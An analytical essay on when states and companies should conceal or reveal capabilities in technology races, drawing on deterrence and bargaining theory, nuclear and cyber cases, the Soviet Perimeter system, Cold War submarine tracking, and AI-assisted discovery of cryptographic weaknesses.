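# Secret and Publicly Known Capabilities in Technology Races: When to Conceal, When to Reveal

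## What it means for a capability to be worth more secret or more known

States and companies competing over a technology must repeatedly decide whether to hide what they can do with it or let others know. The right choice depends on the capability. For example, the ability to read another country's coded messages loses most of its value once that country finds out, because it will switch to a code that the code-breakers can't yet read.

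Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a satire of nuclear strategy, depicts the opposite case. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine, which will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks with nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador tells the Americans about the machine only after a rogue American general has ordered such an attack. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects that the whole point of the machine "is lost" if its owner keeps it secret. The ambassador replies that it was to be announced at the Party Congress on Monday, and adds, "As you know, the Premier loves surprises" (quoted in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, 2006). The machine works as designed, but it has deterred nobody because the Soviets had not yet announced it.

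In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) use the scene to introduce a problem that real armed forces face, but they note that the film's case is an easy one. The Doomsday Machine did not depend on secrecy, so the Soviets could have announced it without making it any less destructive. The decision is harder when a capability stops working once a rival understands it, but its owner still wants the rival to fear it.

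### The basic terms

A *capability* is something a state or company can do with a technology, as distinct from the equipment or the knowledge of how to do it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, complains that defence insiders use the word for hardware, although the Pentagon's dictionary defines it as "the ability to complete a task or execute a course of action". For example, the capability a landing ship provides is putting troops ashore on a foreign coast. This distinction matters because an owner can sometimes prove the ability without showing the equipment. A *technology race* is a contest in which rivals try to gain a capability first or to hold more of it.

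*Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the costs will exceed the gains. The expectation has to exist in the rival's mind, which is why Lindley (2009) treats communication as a necessary condition: "No threats made, no fear created." Holmes cites a formula of Henry Kissinger's that puts the same thought as a product:

deterrence = capability × will × belief

Belief here means the rival's belief in the other two factors. Nobody can measure these factors, but it matters that they are multiplied, because if any one is zero, the product is zero, however large the others are. The product was zero for the Doomsday Machine because its belief factor was zero.

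A capability can't itself deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, slightly overstated this in a remark quoted in *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020): "There's no deterrence in a black [secret] program." Mahnken notes that a state with a record of hiding capabilities and later unveiling them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve, which can make a rival cautious. In that case, the rival is deterred by its general suspicion, to which the particular secret adds nothing.

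*Cryptanalysis* is finding ways to read or forge protected messages without being given the key. It includes forgery because the same mathematics used to hide messages is also used to make digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

A *countermeasure* is anything a rival does after learning of a capability that reduces the capability's effect, such as replacing a broken cipher. Countermeasures exist against nearly everything, but they vary widely in the resources they require and how well they work. A new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns of it, as Green and Long observe, but some other capabilities may not work at all. These fragile capabilities are usually called *clandestine capabilities*. *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, from the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, defines a clandestine capability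 as a military asset that depends on secrecy to be effective. The idea also applies outside the military, since a company's method can be just as fragile.

A *credible signal* is an act or disclosure that a party without the capability could not make, or would lose too much by making. Simply claiming to have a capability rarely qualifies. When the Soviet ambassador in *Dr. Strangelove* describes the Doomsday Machine, an American general calls it "an obvious commie trick". His doubt is reasonable, since an ambassador with no machine could have told the same story. In cryptanalysis, proof can be much stronger. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack on a signature scheme is very easy to verify, because the attacker can hand over the code and anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages of the checker's choosing.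 Someone who had not broken the scheme could not pass this test. But handing over the code also reveals the method. Signing a message chosen by a doubter would persuade nearly as well and reveal much less, though the doubter would still know to change schemes.

### Four things that can be secret or known

The owner of a capability can hide at least four different facts about it, and can decide about each one separately.

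American defence rules treat the existence of a capability as a secret separate from its details. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) covers programs with tighter security than their classification level would normally require, and sorts them into two types. The government admits that an "acknowledged" program exists but classifies details such as its technologies, materials and techniques. Only people with authorisation may know that an "unacknowledged" program exists. An owner can also neither confirm nor deny what others already believe, a policy known as opacity.

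**How good a capability is** includes its range, accuracy, speed and failure rate. In its manual, the Department of Defense (2025) tells officials who decide what to classify to ask whether a system's performance should become known "as a show of force" or stay protected to hide the system's weaknesses. A performance figure gives a rival both a reason to worry and a target to beat. In cryptanalysis, attacks vary widely in strength. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with its AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other improves on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but only in a cut-down version with fewer of the repeated scrambling steps. Neither affected any system in use, so someone who heard only that AI had helped to attack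 AES would have had little basis for judging whether to worry.

A rival that wants to copy a capability needs to know how it works, and a rival that wants to blunt it often does too. In Holmes's example of a long-range anti-ship missile, a navy could convince others that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away and still withhold the technical data on the missile, its sensors and its fire control. Revealing some facts about a capability while hiding others is *selective disclosure*. It protects the missile fairly well, but it does much less to protect the ability to read a broken cipher, because the cipher's users can replace it without knowing how somebody broke it.

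**Whether the owner would use it.** This is the will in Kissinger's product, and it is easy to forget because the film removes the question. The Doomsday Machine fires by itself, so revealing that it existed would also have revealed that it would go off. *Dr Strangelove Discussion*, Avinash Dixit's game-theory notes on the film, points out that a human override would lose this "crucial automatic nature". People decide whether to use real weapons, so a rival that knows everything about a weapon may still not know whether its owner would use it.

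The best choice can differ for each of the four facts. Britain's missile submarines are an example. In its August 2026 guide *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, the UK government says that it has four of them but gives their top underwater speed only as "over 25 knots". According to the guide, their patrols are covert, and the government would consider using their weapons only in extreme self-defence but is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale. The pattern is nearly reversed for a broken cipher. The code-breaking state does best to hide that it has broken the cipher, how much of the traffic it can read and by what method, but it loses little if everyone knows that it would read whatever it could.

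Foreign governments know that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, has a headquarters and what the people there are trying to do, but they do not know which of their ciphers the agency has broken. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), by the journalist Jim VandeHei, describes the headquarters as a centre of the world's most advanced code-breaking, with some tools that have long been highly classified.

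### Who hears a disclosure

An owner that reveals a capability usually has one audience in mind, but others usually learn of it too. Holmes, following Green and Long, names hostile leaders, allies and the domestic public as the audiences of military competition. Technologies that expose a weakness add a fourth audience, the defenders who could repair it, such as the engineers who maintain a piece of software or the banks that rely on a cipher.

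These audiences react differently to the same news. A rival should become more cautious, but it may also build a countermeasure or speed up its own program. Allies look for reassurance that their protector is strong. The public, which pays for the work, may be proud or frightened. Defenders need enough detail to act on, but the same detail would often help an attacker.

A single disclosure reaches several audiences at once because the owner of a capability can choose what to publish but has little control over who reads it. The problem is worst when there are many defenders. If a common encryption method can be broken, for example, everyone who uses it needs a warning, but no private channel reaches them all, and a public warning also reaches the rival.

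A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) shows how owners of a capability can reveal part of it and conceal the rest. On December 5, 2026, the two AI companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies told defenders that the weaknesses were real and that newer encryption standards did not share them, which is a reason to switch quickly. They also told the public that there was no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the methods stayed private. VandeHei writes that it was difficult to warn people without causing panic, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Withholding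 the methods only partly addresses that fear, because any foreign mathematician who read the statement now knew that there was something to find.

A capability's owner has some choice in how to reveal it. Mahnken's list of methods includes speeches, parades, leaked press stories and deliberate displays to satellites. A parade is public, while a weapon left in the open for a rival's satellite to see is closer to a private message, though the rival can publish the picture.

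Audiences also differ in what they can judge. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, where they looked formidable, while American ships kept missiles inside the hull. The American design was the better technology but looked much less impressive. An admiral might have recognized this, but many of the people whose opinions mattered politically were not naval experts.

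Secrecy also affects more people than its owner intends. Rivals who do not know of a capability cannot account for it and may, as Mahnken warns, grow confident enough to start a war they would otherwise have avoided. The owner's own planners may know almost as little, and those who have never learned what a capability does will plan badly for using it. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, many participants lack access to the most secret programs and must take their effects, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust", on trust.

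### The questions to ask, in order

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, summarized the choice in a line that Green and Long quote: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The rule is sound, but an official can't use it alone to decide what to do with a capability that could serve either purpose. The official has to break that decision into smaller questions, whose order matters because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if a capability has value only when used, and a rival who knew about it could easily counter it, its owner has little reason to consider how to reveal it, unless the secret is about to come out anyway.

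1. **Does the capability do its work by being used or by being feared?** Nuclear weapons lean towards fear and cyber weapons towards use, and a state that hides its strength may also miss a settlement that the strength would have won without a fight.

2. **What would a rival do on learning of it?** Mahnken would have officials consider how much the capability matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how fast and at what cost it could respond, and how soon the owner could make the next move. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, expect states to reveal more readily when they could replace what they lose and doubt that the rival can respond.

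3. **How long would the secret last anyway?** A leak, a countermeasure or a second discoverer can end it. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, and in announcing them they noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A secret with a year left is worth less than one with twenty, and the case for giving it up on one's own terms is correspondingly better.

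4. **If the owner conceals the capability, when should it use it, and how can it avoid giving it away?** Using a secret usually leaves the rival with something to explain, such as a convoy that the enemy should not have been able to find.

5. **If the owner reveals the capability, how can it make others believe in it?** The trouble is to produce evidence that a bluffer could not produce while keeping back whatever a countermeasure would need.

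6. **What might the rival be hiding?** The same reasoning applies from the other side, with far less information. A rival's silence fits both a capability it wants to protect and one it does not have.

7. **What does disclosure do to the race itself?** The Defense Department has its classifiers ask whether news of an American achievement would spur another country to speed up its own efforts. A disclosure can help its owner this year and still leave everyone in a faster and more dangerous contest.

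## Does the capability work by being used or by being feared?

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. An armed state uses brute force when it takes what it wants, or holds what it has, by being stronger than whoever stands in the way. Coercion means threatening to hurt people badly enough that they choose to give way, and deterrence is one kind of it.

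Brute force works by being used and doesn't depend on the enemy's decision, so surprise usually helps. Schelling notes that forcible action works against weeds or floods as well as against armies. Coercion works through the victim's decision, so the victim has to know what will happen, what conduct would bring it on, and that complying would avert it. Schelling takes an example from Herodotus. The Persians, hoping to win over some Ionian cities without fighting, told their envoys to promise the cities safety if they abandoned their allies. If the cities refused, the envoys were to describe exactly what would follow, including slavery for the citizens and the loss of their land.

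The same instrument can often serve either purpose. Schelling's example is jail. Jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while jail meant to deter crime succeeds when very few people have to be locked up. Similarly, a navy may want a new missile to sink an enemy fleet or to keep that fleet in port. Under Robert Work's rule, whether to conceal or reveal the missile depends on which of these the navy wants.

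Soldiers don't always find this way of thinking natural. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction to Schelling's ideas for practitioners, says that few officers see killing and dying as just a form of communication. People who think of a capability mainly as something to fight with may be slow to notice what they lose by hiding it.

### Why a state can advertise its nuclear arsenal

Nuclear retaliation is close to a pure case of the power to hurt. As Schelling points out, killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would not have stopped a Soviet attack that had already happened. The threat was useful only before an attack, and only if Soviet leaders expected retaliation. A nuclear state therefore has a strong reason to show its arsenal, but this doesn't explain why showing it is safe.

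*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that most kinds of military power weaken when the enemy learns about them, because the enemy can prepare. Nuclear weapons lose little, because there is no good defence against them. Stopping every incoming warhead is all but impossible, and a single missile that gets through can kill millions. Striking first doesn't remove the threat either if enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back. States make that survival more likely by spreading their warheads across aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines.

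Building a matching arsenal lets a rival destroy your cities but does nothing to protect its own. Two armies can block each other, but in Schelling's words, "pain and grief do not" cancel out.

Soviet leaders kept most military matters secret, but they drove their missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and the press. Gartzke and Lindsay write that the Soviets also let satellites observe their missile and submarine bases. They think this openness deserves some of the credit for preventing war that historians usually give to fear, because each side could see roughly how much damage a war would do.

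Nuclear states still hide a good deal. Countries such as Britain keep their submarine patrols secret because an enemy that knew a submarine's position could try to sink it. Governments also classify much of their command networks, which include the sensors, command posts and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the weapons. Lindsay (2019) stresses in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that warheads without such a network are not a deterrent. These networks can be weak. According to a declassified history quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay, a task group of the US Strategic Air Command reported in 1979 that American warning and communications systems were "fragile" and open to jamming and sabotage.

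A state can display its warheads, which a rival can do little to counter, while hiding the positions and links that a rival could attack.

### Why cyber operations are better used than threatened

Gartzke and Lindsay place offensive cyber operations at the opposite extreme. These are intrusions into computer systems to spy, disrupt or damage, and they depend on a flaw or a trick that the target doesn't know about. Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States used against Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

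Cyberattacks are hard to use as threats. If an attacker describes a planned intrusion in enough detail to convince the target, the target also learns enough to block it. A vague threat is unconvincing because anyone could have made it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such operations are "best used rather than threatened".

They allow for exceptions. A state known for skilled hacking may make others generally more careful, and the authors think the United States benefited in this way when Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks became public. But American officials wanted neither disclosure and deplored the damage to their methods, which suggests they valued the secrets more than the reputation. Criminals who lock a victim's files can make an effective threat if paying them costs less than restoring the system. An attacker may also have planted something in hardware that the victim can't reach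 before the crisis is over. In the last two cases, the threat survives disclosure because the countermeasure is too expensive or too slow.

### When a hidden capability is aimed at a trusted arsenal

The two kinds of capability become most dangerous when combined. Suppose one nuclear state secretly breaks into another's command network and can block a launch. The attacker can't reveal this advantage without losing it, so the victim goes on relying on a deterrent that no longer works.

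Such plans have a precedent. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing an American program called Canopy Wing, which proposed blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the program was meant to help NATO strike first and limit the retaliation, though they admit the details are sketchy.

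Strategists often describe a nuclear crisis as a game of chicken, in which each side can stand firm or submit. Each side's best outcome is to stand firm while the other submits, and its worst is for both to stand firm, because that means war. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* starts from this game and adds uncertainty about whether one side can disable the other's launch system. If the attack works, both sides standing firm is no longer the attacker's worst outcome, so the attacker has much less reason to submit. The victim, unaware of the change, may stand firm too, expecting the attacker to be as frightened as before.

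Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the course of a crisis depends on what the victim discovers about the intrusion. The risk of war is greatest when the victim notices nothing. A victim that finds the intrusion but can't repair the damage learns that its position is worse than it thought, and may either compromise or fire while it still can. If it can repair the damage, the balance is restored, but relations are likely to get worse because it now knows that the other side was preparing to disarm it. A false alarm can also cause trouble, because a state that wrongly believes its network is compromised may give in to a bluff or shoot early. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a crisis between a strong and a weak state, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous, because the strong state is more likely to succeed with the intrusion and the weak one is less likely to find it.

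Gartzke and Lindsay don't test this theoretical argument on actual crises. In an essay summarised in the Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay has written that the difficulty of gaining covert control of a nuclear command network "cannot be overstated". *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargaming study, found that researchers broadly agreed about the danger but could not say which paths from cyber capability to nuclear instability were likely. An attacker unsure whether its intrusion will work also has reason to stay careful, which makes the worst outcome less likely than the simple version of the argument suggests.

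### How a secret can cause a war

Behind this argument is a more general theory of why states fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins with a puzzle. War is costly, so whatever its result, both sides would have done better to agree on that result and skip the fighting. If state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

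*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

to a war. This range exists whenever fighting costs anything. Fearon therefore asks what stops rational leaders from finding a deal inside it.

One of his answers is that leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. They know things about their own forces and their willingness to fight that the other side does not. They can't simply tell each other, because a weak state would gain by claiming to be strong, so the other side has no reason to believe the claim. A strong state may also want to look weaker than it is, to protect its plans or its chance of a successful first strike.

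Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better than any European power how far its own army had improved. Most historians of the war think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians, confident of their strength, refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. They would not have believed a Japanese boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

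States always have secrets and are usually at peace, so private information doesn't make war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting depends partly on chance. So nobody deciding whether to conceal a capability can calculate in advance how much the secret will add to the risk of war.

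*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) considers a state that chooses to hide strength it could show. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from uniting the country. China could have tried to deter them by displaying a large army, but instead it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, under orders to stand motionless whenever an aircraft appeared. In late November the American command, believing that it faced at most 70,000 Chinese soldiers, launched its final offensive, and the Chinese counterattack shattered the offensive.

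Schelling found it hard to explain why China hid its army, since this gave it "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues that China could not have had both. If the army had been visible, American aircraft might have destroyed it before it could fight, and Washington might have sent more forces.

Slantchev models this dilemma. A state that may be strong or weak makes a demand. Its rival either accepts or goes to war, and can pay for more arms before fighting. The extra arms are worth their price only against a strong opponent. A large demand reveals strength, so a strong state that makes one will get either better terms or a well-prepared enemy. Slantchev shows that a strong state will therefore sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one. It settles for worse terms if the rival accepts, so that the rival will be unprepared if it fights instead.

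Two of his results bear on secret capabilities. When war would bring only small losses, a strong state may prefer that its rival reject the modest demand, so that it can fight an unprepared enemy. When being caught unprepared would be especially disastrous, strong states feign weakness less often, because a sensible rival arms itself on slight suspicion. A very damaging surprise is therefore harder to achieve than a moderate one, at least against a rival that knows such a surprise is possible.

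Historians dispute whether Korea fits the model. Some think China wanted a war, in which case it hid its army simply to win and the secrecy needs little explanation.

### A worked illustration

An invented example shows how the cost of war affects the choice. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The owner of a hidden capability has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, but its rival believes the odds are even. War costs each side 0.1. If the two states settle, they divide the prize according to the odds the rival believes in. Let *r* be the owner's chance of winning after it reveals the capability and the rival takes countermeasures.

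| What the owner does | Owner's result if war costs 0.1 | Owner's result if war costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the capability and settles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hides the capability and fights | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Reveals the capability and settles | *r* | *r* |
| Revealing is the best choice if | *r* is above 0.6 | *r* is above 0.5 |

Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and countermeasures would reduce the owner's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55. If the owner revealed the capability, it would get a settlement worth 0.55. A surprise war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the owner, so it fights, and the rival gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both would have preferred to divide the prize 0.7 to 0.3 without fighting. But the rival would agree to that only if it knew about the capability, and once it knew, it would no longer need to concede so much. Japan faced roughly this problem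 in 1904.

If war costs 0.3, the same disclosure becomes worthwhile, because a surprise war yields the owner only 0.4, less than it would get by keeping the capability secret and settling. The owner then gains from revealing the capability if any of its advantage survives the countermeasures.

The switch comes when war costs the owner 0.2, which is exactly what the secret adds to its chance of winning. In general, the owner should reveal the capability if

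*r* > believed odds, and *r* > true odds − cost of war

Nuclear retaliation easily meets both conditions, because countermeasures do little and nuclear war is ruinous. A typical cyber intrusion fails the first condition, because the target repairs the flaw once the intrusion is revealed, and *r* falls back to about 0.5. Its owner therefore gains nothing by revealing it, even when war would be very destructive.

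This simplified example assumes that the rival believes the disclosure, that the owner must settle or fight now, and that the secret has no value in later disputes. It also treats *r* as known, although predicting countermeasures is one of the hardest parts of the decision. A badly frightened rival might arm so heavily that the owner has worse odds than if it had said nothing.

### A hard case: the Soviet Perimeter system

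Perimeter was a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. The military kept it secret even from Soviet arms negotiators. By the reasoning above, the Soviet Union should have announced it, because the harm from a nuclear war would have far outweighed any gain from surprise, and the system had no obvious use except to make retaliation more certain.

The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes how the machine worked. A senior official would switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If the link was working and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If the link was down,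 authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person could then order the launch of command missiles, which would radio launch instructions to the surviving nuclear forces.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), the newspaper article that made Perimeter public, describes the system as more automatic. In that account, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the equipment did everything else, including forming the launch order. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, insisted to Thompson that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to. Yarynich helped build Perimeter, so his version probably deserves more weight on this point. The practical difference may be small, though, because an officer who believed that a nuclear attack had just destroyed the country would be under great pressure to follow the checklist.

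Blair dates a full exercise to November 13, 1984, when a missile in space relayed a launch order to another missile in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the test seemed unremarkable.

One of Thompson's three explanations for the secrecy is habit. The Soviet military hid almost everything, and its failure to tell its own negotiators suggests that it never seriously considered telling Washington. But habit doesn't fully explain the secrecy, because the same military paraded its missiles.

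Soviet officers also feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter. This explanation for the secrecy fits the theory well, because Perimeter was part of the command network, which nuclear states have reason to hide. Canopy Wing suggests that the fear was reasonable. But the fear justifies hiding the system's sensors, radio links and bunkers more than hiding its existence. The United States told the Soviets about the command posts it kept in the air from 1961 to 1990, which could order retaliation if it lost its command centres on the ground.

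Thompson thinks the Soviets built Perimeter mainly to restrain themselves. After the United States placed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes' warning of an attack. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might have launched on a false alarm. With Perimeter switched on, that leader could wait to see whether any bombs fell. This required only that the leaders in Moscow know about Perimeter, which they did.

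This explains why the Soviets built the system better than it explains why they hid it. Telling Washington would not have made Soviet leaders any less patient, and it might have deterred the Americans as well. The evidence is also mostly what Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said many years later. Yarynich gave this account of the system's purpose, but according to West Hawaii Today (2012), he called keeping the system secret "utter stupidity", for the same reason that Strangelove gives in the film. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the host pointed out that the United States had publicised its own missile defence plan as a deterrent, and Thompson's only answer was that the Soviets thought differently about deterrence.

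Keeping Perimeter secret was probably a mistake, but it did less harm than it first appears. The visible Soviet arsenal already gave Washington good reason to expect retaliation. Knowing about Perimeter would have mattered most to an American planner who thought that killing the Soviet leadership might prevent retaliation. If Gartzke and Lindsay are right about Canopy Wing, some Americans were considering such an attack, and they would have overestimated its chances of success because they had never heard of Perimeter.

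Blair's article did little to correct this. Sixteen years after it appeared in *The New York Times*, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Thompson that he had never heard of the system. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

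## What a rival would do on learning of it

Soviet officers hid Perimeter partly because they feared the United States would find a way to disable it. Many decisions to keep a capability secret rest on a similar fear. To judge whether that fear is justified, the owner has to work out what the rival could do with the news.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, *International Security*, winter 2019/20) studies clandestine capabilities, which exploit a weakness that the rival could repair. *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (Long 2016) gives the examples of signals intelligence (the interception of communications), electronic warfare, and some cyber and space systems.

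### The trade-off

Green and Long treat the decision to reveal a capability as a trade-off between political gain, which requires disclosure, and fighting value, which requires secrecy. They think the right choice depends on whether the state is at war, in a crisis or in a long peacetime competition, so they find it too sweeping to conclude, as most earlier scholars did, that states gain little by revealing clandestine capabilities. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, Long explains in International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Unless the state can make its political gain permanent, it has given up its secret for a two-year delay.

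Long thinks permanent gains are easier to get in peacetime. This is plausible because a rival can't recover the years and money it spent on the wrong ships or aircraft. Mahnken, writing in War on the Rocks, likewise argues that a well-chosen disclosure can lead a rival to spend resources on weapons that don't help it.

Green and Long may undervalue disclosure in a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, gives three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during one: to substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The Cuban missile crisis shows how much the second could matter, in an episode described by John LaMonica, a US Air Force major, in a 2021 paper for CSDS, an air force research centre. On October 27, 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the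 Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, thinking he was under attack, said he would prepare the weapon, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it. If the Soviets had told Washington about the torpedo, the Americans might have been more careful. That caution would have been very valuable even if the US Navy had found a countermeasure two years later.

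Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective in combat. In his review of the article, Holmes notes that a crew that never practises with a secret weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly, and that the weapon may not work at all. He otherwise finds the case for occasional disclosure compelling.

### Uniqueness and responsiveness

Green and Long use two variables to predict whether a state in peacetime competition will reveal a clandestine capability.

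*Uniqueness* is the extent to which the owner lacks any other way of doing the same job. An owner with several ways to find enemy submarines can still find them after losing one. According to the journal's summary of Green and Long, states are more likely to signal a capability that "can potentially be duplicated". As Long explains it, this means that the owner has a substitute, which is a separate matter from whether the rival could build a copy.

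*Anticipated responsiveness* is how well the owner of a capability expects a rival to counter it after learning about it. A rival may be able to fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but a flaw in the design of a class of ships can take many years to remove, even if the rival understands it perfectly.

Long combines the variables in a two-by-two table:

| | Rival could fix its weakness easily | Rival would struggle to fix its weakness |
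|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no substitute** | Conceal | Depends on how long the fix would take |
| **Owner has substitutes** | Depends on how much the owner would lose | Reveal |

Canopy Wing, the alleged American program to disrupt Soviet military communications, belongs in the top left. Green and Long consider concealing it an obvious choice, since the program would have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it relied on. They may have done so in the mid-1980s.

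The American response to the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 illustrates the bottom right. The Reagan administration published intercepted radio traffic from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed to the Soviets that the Americans could listen to these conversations. But the United States had other sources, the Soviets would have found new procedures and encryption expensive, and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were powerful enough to resist an overhaul. Green and Long say only that this "may have been why" the administration went ahead. It may equally have decided that the chance to embarrass Moscow was worth losing almost any source of intercepts.

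### How the Soviet Union responded to submarine tracking

The main evidence for the theory comes from American efforts to find Soviet ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Navies find such submarines mostly by their noise. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at this and kept its success secret. Long told International Security that the tracking gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly have got any other way. American officials also expected that the Soviets would quickly fix the problem if they found out, for example by building quieter submarines. The capability was therefore unique and easy to counter, so the theory correctly predicts that the United States would conceal it.

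A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy told the Soviets that the United States could track their submarines, which the American public did not know. Soviet missile submarines had been patrolling fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. The Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range and moved the submarines into "bastions", protected waters near home. The United States needed some time to work out what had gone wrong, and years to recover part of its tracking ability.

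By the 1980s, American admirals were speaking much more openly about this recovered ability, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building truly quiet submarines, however much they learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the purpose was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and persuade them that it was too high to climb. Long judges the disclosure "fairly effective".

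The Walker leak is the more convincing half of this evidence, because the United States did not choose when the Soviets found out, and they responded much as American officials had feared. Even so, the leak can't explain the whole response. Holmes notes that the Soviets had long preferred defence, and that longer-range missiles let them act on that preference. They might have moved their submarines closer to home without Walker, perhaps later.

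The 1980s are harder to interpret. The foreword to *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of Cold War submarine hunting, dates the development of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. The Soviets were therefore solving their noise problem while American officials were publicly relying on Soviet submarines being noisy. Work on the quiet submarines must have begun before most of the testimony, so the testimony probably didn't prompt it. But the submarines suggest that the Americans had underestimated how responsive the Soviets were.

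This matters more to someone using the theory as advice than to Green and Long, who set out to explain what states do. A state that wrongly expects a slow response will still reveal its capability, as they predict, but may regret it. The case is also better evidence for the role of difficulty in countering a capability than for the role of uniqueness, because Long explains the new openness of the 1980s by how hard the fix had become.

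Holmes also complains that the authors are "rather diffident" about what the case means today. He would like a companion essay on what the United States should reveal now that Russia is renewing its submarine fleet and China is deploying its first serious missile submarines.

### Whether the rival would copy it

A rival that can't counter a capability may still be able to build its own. Allison and Herzog raise this concern in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange of letters with Green and Long, where they object that revealing a capability can spread the technology behind it.

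Neither of Green and Long's variables measures the risk that a rival will copy a disclosed capability. Suppose a state has a new kind of sensor that a rival can't jam or hide from, and several older sensors that do the same job. Both variables favour disclosing the new sensor. But if the rival then builds one too, the state's forces become easier to find, and the state may be worse off than it was before the disclosure.

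Green and Long, who replied in the same exchange, had already suggested in their 2017 article revealing what a capability does while deceiving the rival about how it works, as they believe the United States did with stealth aircraft. This would reduce the danger by protecting a method that is hard to guess, but it does much less when the main obstacle to copying is not knowing that the thing can be done.

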